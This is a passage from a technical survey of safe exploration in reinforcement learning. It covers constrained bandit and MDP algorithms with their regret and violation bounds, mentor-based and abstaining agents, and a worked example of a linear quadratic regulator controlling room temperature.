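With α_c = 1, the smallest sufficient value is α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). In the example, this is 1 + 2 × 0.5/0.3 = 4.33. The regret of LC-LUCB is then, with high probability, at most of order

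(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. The 1 in the brackets gives the regret of an ordinary optimistic algorithm, and the fraction is the extra cost of safety. It comes from the wider reward set, which makes the agent spend longer on actions that turn out to be poor. If the starting margin in the example were 0.03 instead of 0.3, α_r would have to be 34.3 and the bound would be about eight times as high. Pacchiano and colleagues write at one point that a smaller fraction makes learning harder, but their own bound shows the reverse. They also prove a lower bound, according to which no algorithm can entirely avoid the cost of a small margin.

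With several constraints, the smallest starting margin determines how large α_r must be.

In ten-dimensional simulations with cost limits (τ) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had less regret than an earlier algorithm based on random noise. The problem was hardest at 0.2. At 0.8 the constraint was not binding, because the best action had a cost below 0.561. Each result is an average of only ten runs.

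### Optimism about safety as well

LC-LUCB needs a known safe action. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study the case where the agent has none. Some violations are then unavoidable, because even the first action may be unsafe. They argue that the agent should explore aggressively at the beginning to learn quickly which actions to avoid.

Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, is therefore optimistic about both reward and cost. It chooses the action with the highest value of

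optimistic reward − Z × (optimistic cost above the limit)

The penalty weight Z grows with every violation, and after k episodes (separate runs) it is at least about k. An action carries no penalty while it might still be safe, but once the data show that it is unsafe, the penalty soon outweighs any reward.

Wei and colleagues add up the violations without letting safe steps cancel unsafe ones. For linear costs, they prove that the total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, which is the best possible rate in their setting. Between 100 and 10,000 episodes, the bound on the total grows tenfold, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls to a tenth.

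This is a reasonable way to learn which notifications annoy an app's users, but a car that learned its stopping distance this way would crash mostly early on.

### When to stop enlarging the safe set

LC-LUCB has no separate phase for learning about safety. In problems with many states, an agent may have to travel or run whole experiments to enlarge its known-safe set, so algorithms need a rule for when this is worthwhile. In Wachi and Sui's method, the agent learns the safe region first and then collects reward. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), the agent enlarges the set only where a reward-seeking algorithm would go. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores wherever its model is most uncertain, as long as this is safe.

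The three algorithms solve different problems:

| Algorithm | What the agent has to learn | What must stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui) | The reward and safety of each state | Every state it visits |
| GoOSE (Turchetta and colleagues) | The reward and safety of each option | Every option it tries |
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | How its actions change the state | The expected total cost of each episode |

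All of these algorithms need a safe starting point and a bound on how irregular the unknown functions are. SNO-MDP and GoOSE also assume that the agent knows exactly where each move leads, and ActSafe assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action.

### Learning the safe region first

In the first phase of SNO-MDP, the agent repeatedly travels to the most uncertain state that could enlarge its safe region. In the second, it stays inside that region and follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Separating the phases simplifies planning, because the agent can ignore uncertainty about safety once the region is fixed.

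Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent visits only safe states and follows a near-optimal policy at all but a limited number of steps. Near-optimal here means close to the best policy within the largest region that the agent could safely learn about. The limit on the number of steps without a near-optimal policy grows with the size of that region and, roughly, with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error makes the limit about four times as large.

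Much of this exploration may be useless. Once brake tests show that μ is at least 0.53, a car on a road with a speed limit of 25 m/s gains nothing from more of them. SNO-MDP therefore has an optional rule for stopping exploration early. The agent assumes that every state in its safe region has the lowest plausible reward, and that every state outside it that might be safe has the highest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the safe region, the agent stops exploring. Wachi and Sui prove that the policy remains near-optimal. A more practical version also accounts for how likely the outside states are to be safe, but it has no such proof.

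They tested the algorithm on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, with randomly generated rewards and slopes above 25° counting as unsafe. A reward of 1 is what an agent with full knowledge would earn:

| Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP, which ignores reward | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| An earlier algorithm that seeks reward throughout | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP with early stopping | 0.78 |
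| SNO-MDP with the practical stopping rule | 0.81 |

No algorithm took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP collected less reward than an algorithm with no guarantee of near-optimality, because its long first phase left it less time to collect reward.

### Enlarging the safe set on request

GoOSE is an add-on for algorithms that don't account for safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of options known to be safe and an optimistic set of options that might be safe. The reward-seeking algorithm proposes an option from the optimistic set. If the option is known to be safe, the agent tries it. If not, GoOSE takes measurements at safe options that could show whether the proposed option is safe. Eventually it either adds the proposal to the safe set or finds that no safe measurement can establish its safety. In the second case, GoOSE removes the proposal and the algorithm proposes another.

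For example, if the reward-seeking algorithm proposes 25 m/s, the car needs a brake test at 0.54 g and none harder, whereas SafeOpt would keep testing near the limit. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls how SafeOpt enlarges the safe set "undirected".

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE tries only safe options. In the worst case, it explores everything it can safely reach, and they bound the number of measurements this takes. Apart from these measurements, the reward-seeking algorithm makes the same choices it would make if it were given a suitable safe set at the start. If its regret would grow slowly on that set, its regret also grows slowly with GoOSE.

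In 800 artificial grid worlds, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a safe path to a goal. In 64 scenarios with maps of Mars, it needed 30% as many, and its exploration cost was 13% of SafeMDP's. A competing algorithm's exploration cost was under 1% of SafeMDP's, but it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step and may not find a path even when one exists.

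These results support the claim about efficiency better than the one about safety. Turchetta and colleagues, like Wachi and Sui, fixed the width of the error band in their experiments. A fixed width made SafeOpt unsafe in many of the runs by Fiedler and colleagues.

### Exploring wherever the model is uncertain

ActSafe learns a model of how actions change the state. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task's reward and chooses the safe policy expected to take the agent through the states and actions where the model's predictions are most uncertain. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost is within the limit under every plausible model. After this phase, the agent uses the model to maximize the task's reward within the same constraint.

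Using Gaussian processes, As and colleagues prove that ActSafe, with high probability, keeps the expected total cost of every episode within the limit and, after enough episodes, finds a policy that is near-optimal among those the agent could safely reach. But the number of episodes sufficient for near-optimality grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

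In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes and then had to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring, but a version that used its best estimate instead of the worst case did, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. Both ended up with a higher reward than ActSafe, so ActSafe's pessimism lowered its reward even after the exploration phase.

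Ignoring reward is useful if the agent will later need its model for several tasks. For a single task, GoOSE's approach is likely to waste fewer measurements if the agent already knows where its moves lead.

### Optimistic exploration with neural networks

Linear models and Gaussian processes can't easily handle camera images or heavy traffic, so researchers use neural networks for such problems, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) combines this approach with optimism about reward. Its algorithm, COX-Q, limits the expected total cost. It trains several networks, called critics, to predict the total future reward and cost of an action, and uses the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

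While collecting data, COX-Q shifts each action that the current policy proposes. If the predicted cost is within the limit, it shifts the action in the direction that raises the optimistic reward fastest. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it searches for a direction that does not lower the reward or raise the cost. It then limits the size of the shift. For example, if the limit is 5, the predicted cost is 4, and each unit of shift adds 2 to the cost, the shift can be at most (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have been above the limit.

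Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in a driving simulator in which the other vehicles react to the car. They compared it with ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost of doing so, and with CAL, which has no optimistic exploration. The table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs after training, and the number of times the car collided or left the road during about 500,000 steps of training:

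| Scenario | Test collisions: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Unsafe events in training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

Limiting the cost of exploration cut unsafe events by about half in overtaking and at the T-junction, and by more than two thirds at the intersection. The car also drove less hesitantly, running out of time in none of the 2,000 overtaking tests with COX-Q, compared with 887 with ORAC. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario, so optimism still made training less safe, although it led to fewer collisions afterwards. Li and colleagues trained each policy only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

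A method that crashes or leaves the road more than a thousand times before it learns to cross an intersection can only be used in a simulator.

### What neural networks take away

The most important loss is a confidence set with a proven guarantee. For LC-LUCB, a theorem specifies how much uncertainty to allow for so that the set contains the true values with high probability. No such theorem covers the disagreement among a few neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which Li and colleagues name as the main limitation of COX-Q. Its critics may give estimates that are too similar in situations that are rare in their data, where a warning would be most useful.

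The limit on exploration costs then becomes unreliable too, because COX-Q calculates the permitted shift from the predicted cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not control costs well when these predictions are poor, especially early in training. In navigation tasks where the robot seldom met a hazard, the critics at first underestimated the cost, and the robot exceeded the limit.

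The neural-network version of ActSafe is also not safe from the first step, because a network with random initial weights has no information about which actions are safe. Yarden As and colleagues therefore let it collect data for 200,000 steps without enforcing the constraint. This phase, which they compare to collecting initial data under supervision, made up less than 5% of all the data. Afterwards, ActSafe still sometimes violated the constraint, but much less than the methods they compared it with.

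Neither neural-network algorithm has a bound on regret or a proof that its policy becomes near-optimal. Experiments can show that such an algorithm breaks the constraint less often than its competitors in the tasks tested, but nobody can calculate beforehand how often it will break the constraint in a new task.

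## What the agent must know at the start, and the cost of a thin margin

The neural-network version of ActSafe violated its constraint early on because an untrained network has no information about which actions are safe. Any agent that starts without this information has the same problem, whatever algorithm it uses.

### Why a novice cannot be safe

Suppose an agent has two buttons and knows only that one is safe and the other is not. It has no data before its first press, so its choice can't depend on which button is safe. If it presses the left button with probability p, it fails with probability p when the left button is unsafe and with probability 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. If only one of ten buttons is safe, every strategy fails with a probability of at least 90% in some environment.

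A safety guarantee must hold in every environment consistent with what the agent knows at the start. If each action is unsafe in at least one of these environments, the agent has no first action that is guaranteed to be safe. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent must take that action before it has any data to learn from.

Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in their problem, where the cost limit applies from the first round. The agent doesn't have to know that action's reward or cost at the start. It can repeat the action until it has estimated both, and then start to explore.

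The difficulty remains when danger appears only as a very bad reward, without a separate constraint. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an extreme version called the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two actions has an unlimited positive reward and the other an unlimited negative one, and the agent can only guess which is which.

In the car example, the starting knowledge was that μ is at least 0.3, based on measurements other people had made on other roads. If the starting knowledge were only that μ is greater than zero, the only speed known to be safe would be zero, because at any other speed the car would need more than 60 m to stop on a slippery enough road. The car would then have to stand still, which provides no information about grip.

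Starting knowledge determines how well the agent can learn, as well as whether it can start. If the agent knows only that μ is at least 0.001, the car may drive at 1.1 m/s, and at that speed it can safely brake as hard as possible to measure the grip. But if μ is actually 0.7, the stop takes only 0.16 seconds, and a timing error of 0.05 seconds could put the estimate of μ anywhere from 0.53 to 1.02. From 18.8 m/s, the same error would give an estimate between 0.69 and 0.71.

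The car also has to know that its brakes work and that its sensors detect obstacles. Even standing still is safe only in some places, and a car already moving at 25 m/s can't choose it. Such a car needs a known-safe policy, such as slowing down gently and pulling over. Engineers have to provide this policy in advance, for example by training it in simulation.

### An agent that rules nothing out

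*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that start with almost no assumptions. The environment can be any computable one, meaning that a computer program can calculate its probabilities as accurately as desired. Its rules may change over time, and it never restarts.

They ask what happens if the agent is to become optimal in all of these environments. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, with probability one,

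(value of the best policy from the agent's present position) − (value of the agent's own policy) → 0

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time goes to zero. Both criteria are much less demanding than low regret, because they compare the agent only with what is still possible. For example, an agent that has driven a car into a ravine counts as optimal if no policy could get the car out.

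Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. An agent is *incapacitated* if it no longer keeps getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. They chose the word because a real-world agent that can't destroy itself usually can't do much else. For example, a car without wheels can't crash because it can't drive. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, because opportunities for destruction may continue as long as they become rare.

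The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no sequence of actions brings nearly the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. Without this assumption, an agent that was already earning nearly the maximum reward could stop exploring. But the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments try everything anyway, so the result applies to them even without this assumption.

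### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof compares the true environment with an invented one. Here is the idea, applied to a car that keeps coming across walls:

1. Suppose the car never drives into a wall at full speed.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that driving into a wall once brings the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so it is one of the environments in which the car must become optimal.
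3. The car receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and never hits a wall in the second world either.
4. In the second world, the best policy at every wall has a value of 1. The car's own value stays clearly below 1, because of the No Heaven assumption. The car therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts what it was supposed to achieve.

If the car has already hit five walls, the same argument applies to a world where hitting the sixth brings the reward. The car must therefore take every action infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance to. If each attempt destroys the car with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1%, that bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

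In the earlier comparison of actions A and B, which used a similar pair of environments, an agent that met its constraint could lose 0.4 per round forever because it almost never tried B. An agent that must avoid any permanent loss has to try B, however harmful B might be. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

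An agent that weighs probabilities can also leave such a question unanswered. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives each a prior probability, and maximizes its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues use an example to show how such an agent might stop exploring. Action 0 always pays 0.5. There is a 50% chance that action 1 never pays; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 99%, and another trial is worth less than 0.46. The agent then does better by sticking to action 0, even though action 1 might start paying at step 200. An agent that stops exploring like this is not asymptotically optimal,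 but it may survive. How much it risks depends on its prior probabilities, which somebody has to choose.

### What the theorem implies for narrower agents

A car does not need to become optimal in every computable world. The car in the example considers only roads on which μ is between 0.3 and 0.9 and stopping distance follows the textbook formula. Crashing earns no reward on any of these roads, so the second step of the proof fails. The car can approach its best safe speed without hitting anything, just as SafeOpt approaches the best action it can safely reach.

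The theorem therefore shows that an agent can't be safe and eventually optimal while keeping every possibility open. It has to give up one of the three, so the theorem doesn't rule out safe exploration. The car gives up the last, and it is unsafe if the road turns out to be one it had excluded, such as an icy one. This is usually acceptable for a machine with a single job in a well-understood setting. It is harder for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet. Cohen and colleagues say they study general environments to understand advanced agents in the real world.

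The theorem also sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, which could take longer than anyone would run the agent. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If engineers test a car on a track where nothing can damage it, destruction is inaccessible from the start, so the car counts as incapacitated and the theorem holds without any harm to it. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that nearly every mistake made while learning is reversible, such as one that breaks an arm rather than a neck.

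### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or an older program that people already trust. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must avoid the disasters the operators are worried about.

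Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to the policies that the mentor might be following. It then calculates how much it would expect to learn, measured by the change in these probabilities, if the mentor took over for m steps. The probability of handing over is a weighted average, over all lengths m, of

min{ 1, (η/m) × expected information gain from m steps }

where the designer chooses η. The weight of each length is 1/(m(m + 1)), so a single step has a weight of one half and two steps a weight of one sixth. The calculation also includes stretches that would have begun a few steps earlier, so the mentor has a reasonable chance of completing a long one.

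Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. An agent could match the mentor by handing over every time, but it could then never surpass the mentor and would take up all of the mentor's time. Mentee's handover probability goes to zero because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept handing over with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually have to remove more uncertainty than it started with, which is impossible.

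Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, dispensers that often gave a reward of 1, and traps that gave −30 at every step after the agent fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. A mentor can therefore be useful without being skilled, although most real agents can't expect to have one that knows every trap.

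Mentee solves only the exploration half of the problem that Schiffer and Janson describe. It explores as safely as its mentor acts, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalizes badly. For example, if the mentor always drives at 18 m/s, the agent might wrongly predict that 32 m/s is safe too.

A mentor could instead watch and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognize the danger, because it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But they expect complex environments to contain dangerous sequences of actions that a mentor would not recognize as dangerous and would avoid only because they are unfamiliar. An agent designed by Kosoy avoids this problem by taking an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so. That requires a limited number of states that the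 agent can observe fully, so it would not suit driving, where a road never looks exactly the same twice.

### Agents that may abstain

More recently, Plaut and colleagues proved regret bounds for agents that ask a mentor only a limited number of questions. In a study that first appeared in 2025, Liaw and Plaut point out that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical, and they study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain.

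In each round, the agent observes an input, which is a list of n numbers describing the situation. It then either abstains, which always earns zero, or commits by following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well at the origin, which represents a familiar input, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

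Two impossibility results show how cautious the agent has to be. In the first, unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do when they try every action once, can then have infinite expected regret. In the second, every input lies at a distance of T, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might earn either 1 each time or 1 − LT, and the agent has no safe way to find out which. It may lose about LT if it commits even once and miss a total reward of T if it never does, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T either way.

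Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can commit only on inputs within a distance of ln T from the origin, and it abstains on all others. When T is a million rounds, this distance is 13.8. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data from that cube show that its average reward is negative, after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube. From then on it abstains in that cube.

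Regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × P(an input lies outside the trusted region)

With one number per input, the first term is T^(2/3), but with ten it is T^(11/12), which is almost proportional to T. The method is therefore useful mainly when a few numbers can describe the situation.

This agent can abstain, but it still makes mistakes inside the trusted region, where it assumes the best about any cube it is unsure of. Each mistake can lose up to roughly L × ln T, which Liaw and Plaut count as bad but not catastrophic. Their model also treats any single loss as recoverable if the run is long enough. They list this as a limitation, because a self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

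Abstaining also has to be possible. A program that flags medical scans can leave a difficult one to a doctor, but a car moving at 25 m/s can abstain only if it has a fallback policy that works from its current state.

### Why a thin margin is expensive

Even an agent that knows a safe action may barely be able to learn if that action is almost at the limit. The car that was learning how strongly it responds to steering had 1 m to spare on each side of the lane, so it could steer by up to 0.5° and needed 16 tests to estimate the response to within 0.1. With only 10 cm to spare, it could steer by at most 0.05°. The estimate from each test would then have ten times the error, so the car would need 100 times as many tests, or 1,600.

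Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound shows how much of this cost is unavoidable. For any algorithm that meets the constraint in their linear problem, there are rewards and costs for which the regret is at least of order

max( d√T, (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² )

As before, T is the number of rounds and d is the number of dimensions. The safe action earns r₀ and has cost c₀. The starting margin is τ − c₀, where τ is the cost limit, and the most the agent could gain by leaving the safe action is 1 − r₀.

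The first term, d√T, also applies to an agent without a constraint. The second comes from the safety constraint. If 1 − r₀ is 0.5, the second term is 50 for a margin of 0.1 and 5,000 for a margin of 0.01. It doesn't grow with T, so it becomes unimportant in a long enough run. With ten dimensions, d√T reaches 50 after 25 rounds but takes 250,000 rounds to reach 5,000.

These figures leave out the constants. The exact theorem divides the first term by about 59 and the second by 21, so 50 and 5,000 become 2.4 and 238. The theorem also applies only if the run is long enough for such losses to build up, which in two or three dimensions means about 2,200 rounds for the larger margin and 220,000 for the smaller one.

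The form of the second term makes sense if we think of the steering tests. The number of cautious rounds needed to learn anything grows with 1/(τ − c₀)², and in each the agent may lose up to 1 − r₀. If the margin is only about 1/√T, these rounds take up a fixed share of the run. Regret then grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink.

The lower bound doesn't settle exactly how much a thin margin increases regret. The upper bound for LC-LUCB multiplies √T by the inverse of the margin, while the lower bound adds a term with the inverse square. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the inverse square is the best possible.

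Designers can sometimes widen the starting margin by choosing a more cautious starting action, but they can't change the slack at the best action. With a limit of 0.5, lowering c₀ from 0.49 to 0.4 is worthwhile even if r₀ also falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because the second term in the formula falls from 5,000 to 80.

### Finding a policy with more room

An agent may also be able to improve its margin by itself. Researchers have studied this in constrained Markov decision processes that limit the expected total cost of each episode. The margin then belongs to a whole policy. Let m be the starting margin and M the largest margin of any policy. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed at most 5 units of battery charge per trip. The policy it knows uses 4.9, so m is 0.1. If a slower policy that it hasn't discovered uses 2, and none uses less, M is 3.

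Kitamura and colleagues use only the starting policy's margin. Their algorithm follows the known policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy's cost is more than half of m. Otherwise, it combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, as LC-LUCB does. The number of episodes with the known policy grows only with the logarithm of T, where T is now the total number of episodes. Regret is of order √T/m + 1/m², so a thin margin increases regret throughout the run. The method works for problems with very many states, as long as rewards, costs and transitions have a linear structure.

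Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, a paper from October 2026, show that this is avoidable if a roomier policy exists. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for one:

1. It finds the policy that would have the largest margin if the data were as favourable as they could be. This gives an optimistic estimate of M.
2. It calculates the candidate's worst-case cost, which gives a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin.
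3. If m or the candidate's pessimistic margin is at least half the estimate of M, the search ends, and that policy becomes the new safe policy.
4. Otherwise, it tries out the candidate in some randomly chosen episodes and follows the known policy in the rest. Then it updates its estimates and starts again.

In the fourth step, the probability of using the known policy has to be high enough to keep the expected cost within the limit:

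probability of known policy = (worst-case cost of candidate − limit) / (worst-case cost of candidate − cost of known policy)

If the robot's candidate might use up to 9 units, the robot must follow the known policy on (9 − 5)/(9 − 4.9), or about 98%, of trips, and can try the candidate on only one trip in 41. If the known policy used 4 units instead of 4.9, the robot could try the candidate on one trip in five.

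The search takes a number of episodes of order 1/(mM) at most, and the regret of the whole run is of order

√T/M + 1/(mM)

The small margin m now appears only in a term that doesn't grow with T. For a million episodes with m = 0.01 and M = 0.1, ignoring constants and problem size, √T/m is 100,000, while the new bound is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The algorithm doesn't need M as an input, and the bound holds even if an opponent changes the rewards from episode to episode.

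Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on m, M and T by more than logarithmic factors. For the second term, they compare two environments that differ only in that two actions swap costs, so the action with margin M is different in each. A policy that is safe in both environments can choose these actions with probability only about m/M. Each such choice provides information proportional to M², so an episode provides about m/M × M² = mM, and the agent needs about 1/(mM) episodes to tell the environments apart. If no policy has a larger margin than the known one, M equals m and the term becomes 1/m². This agrees with Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound, whose proof uses the same kind of example.

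However, the constraint in these results is on expected cost. When MA-OPS tries a candidate on one trip in 41, that trip may well exceed the limit. The constraint holds in every episode only because the random choice counts as part of the policy, so the expected cost averages over it. As with the choice between actions A and B, this kind of randomizing is suitable when the limit is on battery use, but not when it is on crashes.

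### What a relaxed constraint buys

Replacing a limit on every action with a limit on expected cost makes some otherwise impossible problems solvable, such as the bandit with unrelated actions. But Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for that bandit still grows as the margin shrinks, because it contains the factor (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). The margin disappears from the bound only if the agent is allowed to exceed the limit.

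Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure what a small allowance is worth. They count the episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. There are S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the policy it finds may also exceed the cost limit by ε, the number is of order

S·A·H³/ε²

which is the best possible rate even without a constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, it is of order

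S·A·H⁵/(ε²M²)

The second number is H²/M² times the first. The largest margin M can't be more than H, because the cost of each step is at most 1. If M is a tenth of H, ruling out any excess takes 100 times as many episodes, and if M is a hundredth of H, 10,000 times as many.

The difference comes from back-off. With H = 20, M = 2 and ε = 1, an agent that may slightly exceed the limit aims for 0.5 above it. An agent that may not exceed the limit has to aim below it without losing too much reward. Lowering the target by Δ can reduce reward by up to ΔH/M, which is 10Δ here, so Liu and colleagues set Δ to 0.05. The second agent then has to know the costs to within about 0.05 instead of 0.5, and this tenfold increase in accuracy takes 100 times the data.

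Both numbers describe the agent's final policy. In either case, the agent may exceed the limit while it is learning, and Liu and colleagues let episodes below the limit offset those above it when adding up violations. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies the agent has used, so it too meets the limit only on average. "Zero violation" is therefore a much weaker guarantee here than it is for Zuo and Stradi.

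With a larger allowance, the agent doesn't need a known safe policy. Zuo and Stradi describe a 2025 algorithm, CV-OPS, that starts without one and searches for a policy with a margin of at least M/2. It violates the constraint during the search, but the total violation is at most of order 1/M⁴, regardless of how long the algorithm runs.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a limit on every step, requiring only that a safe policy exists. Like Wei and colleagues' LSVI-AE, its algorithm, SVAE, treats every action as potentially safe until the data show that it is unsafe. Its total violation, counted in the same way, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total grows much more slowly, as a power of log T.

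The table compares these results, with T as the number of episodes and logarithmic factors left out. The first two rows also leave out the size of the problem. The bounds measure different things, so only their dependence on the margins is comparable:

| What the agent must respect | Bound | If the margin is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost in every episode (Kitamura and colleagues) | Regret √T/m + 1/m² | First term × 10, second × 100 |
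| The same limit, with a search for a roomier policy (Zuo and Stradi) | Regret √T/M + 1/(mM) | Smaller m: first term unchanged, second × 10 |
| Limit on the final policy only (Liu and colleagues) | S·A·H⁵/(ε²M²) episodes | Smaller M: × 100 |
| Final policy at most ε over the limit (Liu and colleagues) | S·A·H³/ε² episodes | No change |
| Limit on every step, with violations during learning (Zuo and colleagues) | Total violation H√(S·A·T) + S²·A·H² | No change |

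Zuo and colleagues add that a constraint can make learning easier. Suppose a van can take a bridge that sometimes closes or a road that always takes 40 minutes. If a weight limit rules out the bridge, the van's travel times no longer vary, and it has less to learn about them. Their bound on regret depends on how much the total reward varies under safe policies. If it doesn't vary at all, the bound grows only as a power of log T instead of as √T. The agent still has to find out which actions are unsafe, which can take a long time when an action is only slightly over the limit or rarely leads to a dead end.

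## A fully worked case: controlling a linear system with unknown dynamics

Schiffer and Janson prove their results for one of the simplest control problems in which an agent has to learn, perform well and stay safe at the same time. The system's state is a single number, the agent's control is another, and two unknown constants determine how the state responds. This simplicity lets us calculate how much the safety constraint reduces performance, from a single step to a run of a million steps.

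### The system and its cost

At each step, the agent observes the state x and chooses a control u. The next state is

next x = a·x + b·u + w

where w is random noise with a mean of zero. The agent doesn't know a or b. Each step costs

q·x² + r·u²

where q and r are known, so the agent should keep x near zero while using little control. Control theorists call this problem the linear quadratic regulator.

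Schiffer and Janson mention room temperature as an application. Here x is the number of degrees above or below the target, u is the amount of heating (or cooling, if negative), and w covers draughts and sunshine. The constant a is the share of a deviation that would remain at the next step without heating or cooling, and b is the effect of one unit of heating. For illustration, a, b and q are all 1, and r is 2.

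If the agent knew a and b and had no safety constraint, the best controller would be u = −K·x, with K given by a standard formula. In the example K is 0.5, so the controller removes half of each deviation. With noise of variance 1, its average cost is 2 per step.

The safety constraint is that the expected next state must stay between two limits:

lower limit ≤ a·x + b·u ≤ upper limit

In the example the limits are −1 and 1. If the room is 3 degrees too warm, the unconstrained controller sets u to −1.5, which leaves an expected deviation of 1.5 degrees. To satisfy the constraint, the agent has to cool by at least 2 units.

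### Why the limit is on the expected state

The limit applies to the expected temperature because that is all the agent can control. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it has no maximum, so in a long enough run the actual temperature will exceed any fixed limit whatever the agent does.

When the noise is bounded, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. Suppose the noise changes the temperature by at most 2 degrees and the room must stay within 3 degrees of the target. Keeping the expected temperature within 1 degree of the target guarantees this.

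Even when the noise is unbounded, limiting the expected state keeps the actual state within wider limits with high probability. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the total risk over 10,000 steps may be at most 1%. Schiffer and Janson divide this risk equally among the steps and between the two sides, which allows a risk of one in two million for each side at each step. Normally distributed noise exceeds 4.9 standard deviations on one side with about that probability. Keeping the expected temperature within 1 degree of the target therefore keeps the actual temperature within 5.9 degrees of it.

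This problem is much easier than driving in one respect, because the system has no dead-end states. As long as b isn't zero, an agent that knew a and b could bring the expected state back between the limits in a single step, however far away it was.

### What the agent has at the start

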